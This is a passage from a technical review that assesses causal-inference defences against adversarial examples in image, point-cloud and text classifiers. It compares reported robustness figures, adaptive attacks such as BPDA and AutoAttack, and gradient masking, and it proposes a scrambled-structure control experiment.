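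Better attacks lowered the robustness figures. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computes exact gradients by recalculating intermediate steps instead of storing them, and finds that DiffPure and a related defence are less robust than originally claimed. It also questions whether AutoAttack is reliable for testing these defences, because the version meant for randomised defences is sometimes weaker than the standard one. *DiffAttack* (2023) optimises the perturbation to disrupt intermediate stages of denoising as well as the final prediction, and reports a large improvement over earlier adaptive attacks. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-test that put robust accuracy at 45.83%.

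Averaging gradients over random draws, the usual way to handle randomness, may not be enough either. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that the average can hide a good direction of attack, and that evaluating each image only once understates the risk of repeated attempts. If an attacked image fools a random defence 10% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

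CausalDiff runs an optimisation twice on each image, and the most relevant recent work is about defences that optimise in this way. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) warn that attacks which skip the optimisation, or compute its gradients incorrectly, can make such a defence look far more robust than it is. Score-Opt, which also purifies images by gradient steps on a diffusion model's error, is an example. They list one version at 90.07% under BPDA, which replaces difficult gradients with a simple approximation, and at 65.62% under PGD. Both attacks average over random draws and use a budget of 8/255.

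Their own defence shows a similar drop. Its basic version scored 88.27% against an attack that approximated the whole inner optimisation by one step, but 71.09% on 128 images against a version of AutoAttack that followed every step. They also tested DiffPure against DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that uses smooth perturbations chosen to look natural, and DiffPure's accuracy fell to 0.0%. DiffBreak does not keep the change to each pixel within a fixed limit, so this result is not directly comparable with those at 8/255.

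### CausalDiff's adaptive tests and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested CausalDiff more thoroughly than CausalPC or CiiV was tested. They say their attacks compute gradients through purification, the inference of S and Z, and classification. They also ran BPDA with averaging over 20 random draws, and CausalDiff kept 88.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that attack.

These tests leave two gaps. BPDA averages over the randomness but approximates the gradients, and Score-Opt shows how misleading that approximation can be. AutoAttack used gradients through the whole procedure, but the paper does not say whether it averaged them over random draws or how it handled the inner optimisation, where exact gradients require second derivatives.

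The jump from 0.00% to 69.14% when CausalDiff adjusts the encoder's S and Z also needs an explanation. Zhang and colleagues use ten steps with a learning rate of 0.00001, which would barely change S and Z unless the gradients are very large. An image that fools the encoder should then usually still fool it after the adjustment, and the apparent robustness would come from gradients that the attack could not use. A simple check would be to run images that fool the encoder through the full procedure, but the paper does not report one.

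CausalDiff is slow, which makes thorough testing difficult. Classifying one image takes 4.97 seconds on an A6000 graphics card, compared with 2.22 seconds for DiffPure and 0.011 for an ordinary large network. Inferring S and Z takes up almost all of this time, since purification with an ordinary classifier takes 0.29 seconds. An attack with 100 steps and 20 random draws per step would need 2,000 runs, or about 2.8 hours per image, before counting the time to compute gradients. Attacking 512 images would take 59 days on one card, though processing them in batches would reduce this. *Keep It Real* (2025) similarly reports that one limited attack on a diffusion defence took about 2,000 GPU hours. A later, successful attack on a weaker version with nine diffusion steps still took two days on two data-centre cards.

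## What the causal defences share and how strong their evidence is

All the causal defences assume that a network relies on signals that accompany a label without causing it. They differ in what they assume those signals are and in what they must observe to remove them. The tables include CONTA and CATT for comparison, although neither is a defence.

| Method | Original task | Assumed confounder | Causal tool | What must be observed |
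|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | Defending image classifiers | None adjusted for; style predicts the label once the image is known | Soft intervention on the perturbation | Images and labels |
| CONTA | Segmentation from image labels | Context | Back-door adjustment | A mask template for each class |
| DHAT | Defending image classifiers | Background | Subtraction, without a causal graph | A heat map of the object |
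| HICAT | Defending image classifiers | Misleading background | Gated subtraction, without a causal graph | An object mask from a second network |
| CATT | Captioning and visual questions | Hidden common sense | Front-door adjustment | A mediator and features of other images |
| CausalPC | Defending point-cloud classifiers | Hidden noise, including the perturbation | Front-door adjustment | The object's structure and other clouds of it |
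| CISS | Defending text classifiers | Writing style | Noise, described as back-door adjustment | A table of synonyms |
| CiiV | Defending image classifiers | Fragile local patterns | Instrumental variable | The random mask |
| CausalDiff | Defending image classifiers | None adjusted for; the model separates out factors unrelated to the label | Causal model of how images arise | Images and labels |

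The second table gives each method's gain over the closest available baseline without the causal component. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy under attack unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Strongest attack tested | Gain over baseline | Independent re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | AutoAttack | 1.6 to 2.0 | One, by a rival group, far below the published figures |
| CONTA | None | 0.8 to 2.5 in mask quality | None under attack |
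| DHAT | AutoAttack | 0.9 to 1.5 over UIAT | None known |
| HICAT | AutoAttack | 2.2 to 2.7 over UIAT | None known |
| CATT | None | 3.0 to 3.2 in caption score | None under attack |
| CausalPC | Ten attacks not adapted to it | −0.5 to 32.8 over its own filter | None known |
| CISS | Certificate for all listed synonyms | About 7 in certified accuracy, over the best rival | None known |
| CiiV | AutoAttack, apparently without averaging over masks | 1.8 to 4.6 over randomised smoothing | One, about 4 lower, with the same kind of attack |
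| CausalDiff | AutoAttack through the whole procedure | 8.4 over purification alone | None known |

Only two of the defences, CiiV and CausalAdv-M, have been re-tested, and neither re-test settles much. Hua and colleagues, who re-tested CiiV, and Zhang and colleagues, who re-tested CausalAdv-M, each had a competing method to promote. The larger discrepancy was for CausalAdv-M. Zhang and colleagues, who invented CausalDiff, found that its accuracy under AutoAttack was less than half the published figure. But their copy of the network was also only 70.22% accurate on unchanged images, while the CausalAdv paper reports 85.24% for its WRN-34-10, so it was probably not a faithful copy. The CausalAdv code is public, so a third group could settle the matter fairly easily.

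Later papers sometimes report a method's aim as its result. For example, *Point Cloud Completion Guided by Prior Knowledge via Causal Inference* (2023) describes CONTA as using back-door adjustment "to remove the confounding factors". CONTA's experiments measured the quality of its masks, not whether any confounding remained.

### Where the graphs put the perturbation

The methods differ in how they represent an attack in causal terms. In CausalAdv's graph, the perturbation is a separate variable with no effect on the label.

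CausalPC instead includes the perturbation in the hidden variable U, which causes both the point cloud and its label. Its derivation starts from

$$\int P(Z|x)\left[\int P(Y|Z,U)\,P(U)\,dU\right]dZ$$

which averages over U at its natural frequencies, written P(U). This makes sense for scanner errors, which have a distribution that engineers can measure. An attacker's perturbation has no such distribution until the classifier exists, because the attacker computes it from the classifier. If U includes the attack, changing the classifier also changes P(U), and the formula no longer describes a fixed quantity that the classifier could estimate.

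CiiV has no variable for the perturbation. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* treats an attack as tampering with a confounding pattern C that the image already contains. In an example from its appendix, a network has not learned to separate dogs from the grass they stand on, so a change to the grass texture can disrupt the network's "dog" feature even though the grass stays in place and the dog looks the same. This partly answers the objection that an attacker cannot remove a pasture within the perturbation budget, because the attacker only has to alter the part of the pasture's appearance that the network uses.

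Kim and colleagues treat the change an attack makes to the network's features as an instrument, while adversarial double machine learning models the perturbation as a treatment. CausalPC treats the attack as part of the confounder. If so, the attack cannot also supply a valid instrument for the same cause and effect, because an instrument must be independent of the confounder.

The graphs also differ on whether an image causes its label. Liu and colleagues argue that it does, because annotators choose a label by looking at the pixels. P(Y|do(X=x)) then has a useful meaning, which is how people would label image x if shown it. A small perturbation should leave those labels unchanged, as a defence requires.

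On this reading, though, causal adjustment has little to correct. If annotators see only the image, a pasture can influence the label only by appearing in the picture, so the causal graph has no separate arrow from pasture to label. Observing an image and setting it by intervention then give the same label probabilities, so there is no confounding to remove. The network can still misclassify attacked images, because the training data contain none and so hardly constrain its answers on them. Adversarial training directly addresses this failure to generalise beyond the data.

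Real datasets are messier than this, because their builders often search for a class name, collect the images that come back and then ask people to check them. The class name then influences both which images are chosen and their final labels. This can create confounding, but the confounder is the collection process, not the perturbation.

### Is a perturbation a confounder?

A confounder has to cause both variables. In an ordinary attack, the perturbation cannot have caused the label, because the image is already labelled and the network has finished training before the attacker acts. The label can influence the perturbation, since an untargeted attack uses the true label to decide which direction to avoid.

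A side effect of adversarial training, called label leaking, confirms that the label helps determine the perturbation. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained networks on single-step attacks computed from the true label. Some of these networks classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, because they had learned to predict the label from the perturbation.

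The perturbation still isn't a confounder if Y is the network's prediction instead, because, like CiiV's pattern C, it affects the prediction only through the image.

When an attacker poisons training data by changing both images and labels, the attacker's choice is a genuine common cause of the two.

The other qualification concerns the assumption that a perturbation within the budget never changes the true label. This is only approximately true at 8/255 on images as small as CIFAR-10's. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled a very robust network. They estimated that human accuracy under such attacks levels off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer look like their original class. Perfect accuracy is therefore impossible, but the perturbation is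 still not a cause of the recorded label.

It is still worth asking what would happen if a defender treated the perturbation as a confounder and adjusted for it. An attacked image is the sum of a clean image and a perturbation, so anyone who knows x̃ and e also knows that the clean image was x̃ − e. To keep the algebra simple, suppose that e gives no further information about the label. Back-door adjustment and ordinary observation then give

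$$\sum_e P(Y|X=\tilde x-e)\,P(e)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_e P(Y|X=\tilde x-e)\,P(e|\tilde x)$$

The first formula subtracts random perturbations from the image and averages the predictions, which is randomised smoothing with P(e) as the noise distribution. This helps explain why several causal derivations end in an average over noise. The second formula weights each perturbation by how likely it is *given this image*. Purification is similar in that it estimates what the image looked like before the attack.

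Suppose an attacked image could be either a photograph of a cow plus perturbation a or a photograph of a sheep plus perturbation b. Suppose also that a and b are equally common across all attacks, but this cow with a occurs nine times as often as this sheep with b. Adjustment then gives "cow" a probability of 50%, while observation gives it 90%, which is the right answer if the question is what the original photograph showed. Intervening on the attacked image would discard its evidence about which perturbation the attacker used. In practice, attackers adapt, so nobody knows P(e|x̃), the probability of each perturbation given the attacked image, and a smoothing average has the advantage of coming with a certificate of robustness.

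CausalAdv's graph therefore places the perturbation correctly, but CausalPC's does not. A weaker version of CiiV's claim still holds, namely that attacks often work by changing signals the network should not have relied on. Whether or not the perturbation is called a confounder, the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues support this version for some signals, and the "adversarial bugs" of Crawford and colleagues are a counterexample for others.

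### How earlier robustness claims failed

Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record, often because they rely on gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR that year, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full access to the network but offered no certificate. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Plain adversarial training was one of the two defences that held up.

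A defence can hide its gradients in several ways. Some defences apply an operation that has no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values, and attackers get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Others act at random, so each gradient comes from a different version of the network, and attackers average gradients over many random draws. Long chains of computation can also make gradients vanish or explode.

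Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen defences published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, concentrating on papers that had attempted an adaptive evaluation. A common mistake was to attack a complicated loss that included every part of the defence, when a simpler loss aimed at the final prediction worked better. CausalAdv's adaptive attack, which runs PGD on the full training loss, fits this description.

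A causal explanation does not protect a defence from such failures, because the same causal diagram can be drawn for a defence that fails as for one that works. CiiV's paper inadvertently shows this. To show how general their theory is, Tang and colleagues interpret existing defences as ways of removing a confounder from the image. Their examples include random resizing of the image, reconstruction by a generative network and a special encoding of pixel values. All three are among the seven defences with masked gradients in the 2018 study, and of those seven, only reconstruction was not completely broken.

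A more recent defence, *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), closely resembles CiiV. It drew on human vision and combined a network's predictions over several noisy versions of an image. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* reported 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of size 8/255. It also showed that perturbations against the defence looked like meaningful shapes, which seemed to confirm that the network used the same features as people. Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found that the randomness and the way the defence combined predictions caused severe gradient masking. Standard adaptive attacks lowered its accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. CiiV also imitates the eye, adds noise and offers pictures of shape-like perturbations as evidence that it has learned causal features.

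### A checklist for the causal defences

Current practice is to test randomised defences with more than AutoAttack. The attack should follow gradients through every stage of the defence, including any optimisation, as Wesego and Rooshenas argued in 2026. It should average over enough random draws and run until more steps stop helping. Tests should also account for repeated attempts by the attacker.

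RobustBench, the public leaderboard, avoids most of these problems by restricting which networks it accepts. A network must generally have non-zero gradients and always give the same output for the same image, and it may not run an optimisation while predicting. CausalAdv, DHAT and HICAT meet these conditions. CiiV and CausalDiff do not, so their AutoAttack figures are not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

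| Method | Random or iterative when predicting | Attack used gradients through the whole defence | Attack averaged over random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | No | Yes | Not needed |
| DHAT and HICAT | No | Yes | Not needed |
| CausalPC | Random | No | No |
| CiiV | Random | Yes | Not reported |
| CausalDiff | Both | Reportedly, in AutoAttack | Only with approximate gradients |

CISS is missing from the table because a certificate replaces these checks, as long as the attacker stays within the list of synonyms.

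CiiV's results against L2 attacks are also suspicious. At an L2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 86.89% to 82.48%, even though CiiV used a small ResNet-18 trained without adversarial examples. In the CausalDiff experiments, networks adversarially trained against L2 attacks, with synthetic images as extra data, reached 81.05% and 84.77% on the same benchmark. It is more likely that AutoAttack handled the randomness badly than that random masks and noise alone matched adversarial training with extra data. Averaging AutoAttack's gradients over, say, 20 draws would test this.

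The CausalDiff test that averaged over random draws used BPDA, which can be a weak attack. In the same paper, DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy under BPDA but only 53.12% under AutoAttack. The two DiffPure runs had slightly different clean accuracies, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of 28 points. CausalDiff's 88.48% accuracy under BPDA therefore adds little evidence of robustness beyond its 83.01% under AutoAttack.

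CausalPC has the weakest evidence relative to the size of its reported gain. Huang and colleagues measured the large improvement against attacks that were not designed to overcome the defence. An adaptive attack had already reduced the accuracy of DUP-Net, which uses the same filter and PU-Net, to zero.

The defences with the best evidence are thus the ones that leave an ordinary network behind after training. They also have the smallest gains.

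### The gains in scale

CausalAdv, DHAT and HICAT improve on their matched baselines by 0.9 to 2.7 points under AutoAttack. Changes unrelated to causation often have effects of this size or larger. In the CausalAdv experiments, switching from Mądry's loss to TRADES added 2.9 points on the WRN-34-10. One baseline's accuracy differs by 6.5 points between the CAFE and ADML papers.

Synthetic training images make an even larger difference. The CausalDiff paper compares two adversarially trained networks that used images from diffusion models. Under AutoAttack, the 2021 network, which used an older diffusion model, reached 63.28% on CIFAR-10 and 34.64% on CIFAR-100. The 2023 network, which used a newer one, reached 70.90% and 42.67%. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so image quality may not account for all of the improvement of about eight points.

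Bartoldson and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 robustness record to 73.71% in 2024. They trained a very large residual network (WRN-94-16) on synthetic images, and chose the model size and the amount of data by fitting scaling laws for adversarial training. The same laws predict that further scaling will improve robustness only slowly, with a ceiling near 90%.

Also in 2024, Amini and colleagues took networks that already led RobustBench and added a step that removes small deviations of each feature from its mean. *MeanSparse* reports that this raised the CIFAR-10 figure from 73.71% to 75.28%, and accuracy on ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, from 59.56% to 62.12%. Later RobustBench entries may score higher. None of the methods behind these records used a causal graph.

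| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv-T | 54.09% | not tested |
| HICAT | 54.56% | 42.85% |
| HICAT with 200,000 synthetic images | 61.32% | not tested |
| ADML with AWP | 63.1% | not tested |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | not tested |
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 62.12% |

The table shows that researchers have tested causal terms on networks far less robust than those that are now hard to improve. It doesn't show that the terms are useless, because the networks differ greatly in size and training data. MeanSparse adds 1.6 points to the best CIFAR-10 network without retraining it, which is about what CausalAdv adds to a much weaker network.

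A gain at 50% robust accuracy may also disappear at 74%. Part of CausalAdv's advantage over Mądry's method on CIFAR-10 came from less overfitting late in training. A network trained on millions of synthetic images already overfits less, so a term that works mainly as a regulariser would have less to improve. Adding the causal terms to one of the leading training recipes would show whether the gain remains, but nobody seems to have published that result.

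CausalDiff's 83.01% is higher than any figure in the table. However, it was measured on only 512 images, and the defence would not qualify for the leaderboard, so the result is better treated as provisional, rather than as a record, until the defence is tested against a stronger attack.

### The case for causal methods

Surveys of the field are more optimistic, and their arguments go beyond robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers in robustness, security, interpretability and fairness often developed similar methods independently. They argue that Pearl's hierarchy, which ranks questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals, gives these methods a common language. Using that language can expose assumptions. For instance, a researcher who writes down a mediator has to ask whether the confounder also affects it, which CATT's architecture alone would not prompt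 them to do.

However, if researchers keep arriving at the same formulas without causal reasoning, it probably isn't needed to derive them. For example, UIAT and CAFE have very similar training losses, but only CAFE's has a causal derivation.

*A Review of Causal Feature Learning in Deep Learning Image Classification Models* argues on more theoretical grounds that the best features for classification form the Markov boundary of the class variable. This is the smallest set of variables whose values, once known, make all other variables useless for predicting the class. A network restricted to that set would ignore irrelevant signals.

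However, the Markov boundary of the class can contain its direct effects and the other causes of those effects, as well as its own causes. In CAMA's graph, the digit, the writing style and the manipulation all cause the image, so the boundary of the digit consists of the image, the style and the manipulation. Knowing that someone has rotated an image by 180 degrees, for example, helps a reader tell a 6 from a 9. The theory identifies the best features for prediction under a given distribution, but it doesn't imply that those features are hard to attack.

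The review finds that methods that estimate the effects of features need observable confounders and depend strongly on causal assumptions. For methods that learn causal representations, its list of unsolved problems includes weak evaluation and factors that remain entangled. It judges methods that remove spurious correlations to be well targeted but poor at generalising. It also calls for a standard way of building causal graphs for images. Such a standard would be useful because these defences give the perturbation incompatible roles.

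The strongest practical argument for causal methods comes from distribution shift, where the correlations in the test data differ from those in training. GLEAN's invariance penalty and the patch averaging by Mao and colleagues both helped when the test data reversed or changed a known correlation. In those experiments, the researchers knew the spurious signal and could check whether the network still used it. Nobody has a list of the signals that an attacker exploits with perturbations of up to 8/255, which the same check would require.

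### An experiment to isolate the causal part

Most ablations of causal defences remove a whole component. This removes the causal structure, but it also leaves the network with fewer parameters, less noise or weaker regularisation, and any of these changes could explain the drop in accuracy. A better control would keep the component and scramble only the part that carries the causal meaning, so that the network, the computation, the training data and the strength of regularisation stay the same.

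| Method | What stays the same | What the control scrambles |
|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | Second classifier, noise and loss weights | Random feature directions replace those the label layer doesn't use |
| HICAT | All losses and the overall mix of gate values | Each image receives another image's gate and mask |
| CiiV | Masks, noise and size of the loss | Each mask receives another mask's coverage |
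| CausalPC | Number of points and of predictions | Random points of the cloud replace the structure |
| CausalDiff | Diffusion model and size of the factors | The penalty separates two random halves of the factors instead of S and Z |

Stronger regularisation can raise robustness while lowering clean accuracy. In CiiV's ablation on CIFAR-100, multiplying the starting weight of the loss by ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 23.05% to 25.02% and lowered clean accuracy from 58.88% to 55.26%. Increasing β in TRADES has the same kind of effect. Researchers would therefore have to tune the real and scrambled versions with equal effort and compare them at the same clean accuracy. Otherwise the version with the stronger penalty could look more robust whether or not its structure was right.

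The experiment is practical for methods based on adversarial training. CausalAdv's accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points between runs. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.13 points, so a real effect of half a point would be detectable. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, a single accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and a comparison of two versions on the same images has a smaller one. CausalDiff is much harder to test this way because each prediction takes five seconds.

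If the scrambled version did just as well, the gain would come from regularisation or extra computation. If it did worse, the structure would matter, but perhaps not for causal reasons, since an accurate object mask might help just by locating the object. The experiment therefore also needs images with a known spurious signal that is reversed at test time. The causal account would be supported only if the real version both relied less on that signal and resisted attacks better than the scrambled version.

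Nobody seems to have run this experiment in full. CausalDiff's test on artificial data comes close, because it compares a model with separate factors for label and style with one that uses a single factor for both. Zhang and colleagues measured how large a perturbation had to be, judged by its largest change to any input value, before each model changed its classification. The average was 0.38 for an ordinary classifier, 5.30 for the single-factor model and 6.28 for the model with separate factors. Modelling how the data arise made the margin fourteen times as large, and separating the factors added another 18%. But the data matched the assumed graph exactly, and the single-factor model used as a control removed the separation instead of scrambling it.

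On real photographs, the closest test is HICAT's comparison of its learned gate with a gate fixed at 0.5 for every image. The learned gate did better, but its average strength may not be 0.5. Shuffling the learned gates between images would be a better control because it would keep their average exactly the same.

CiiV's ablation with masks but no consistency loss is less informative than it looks, because it does not compare CiiV with a non-causal version. Tang and colleagues describe the masks alone as an approximation of CiiV in which every coverage equals one, so by their account both versions are causal.
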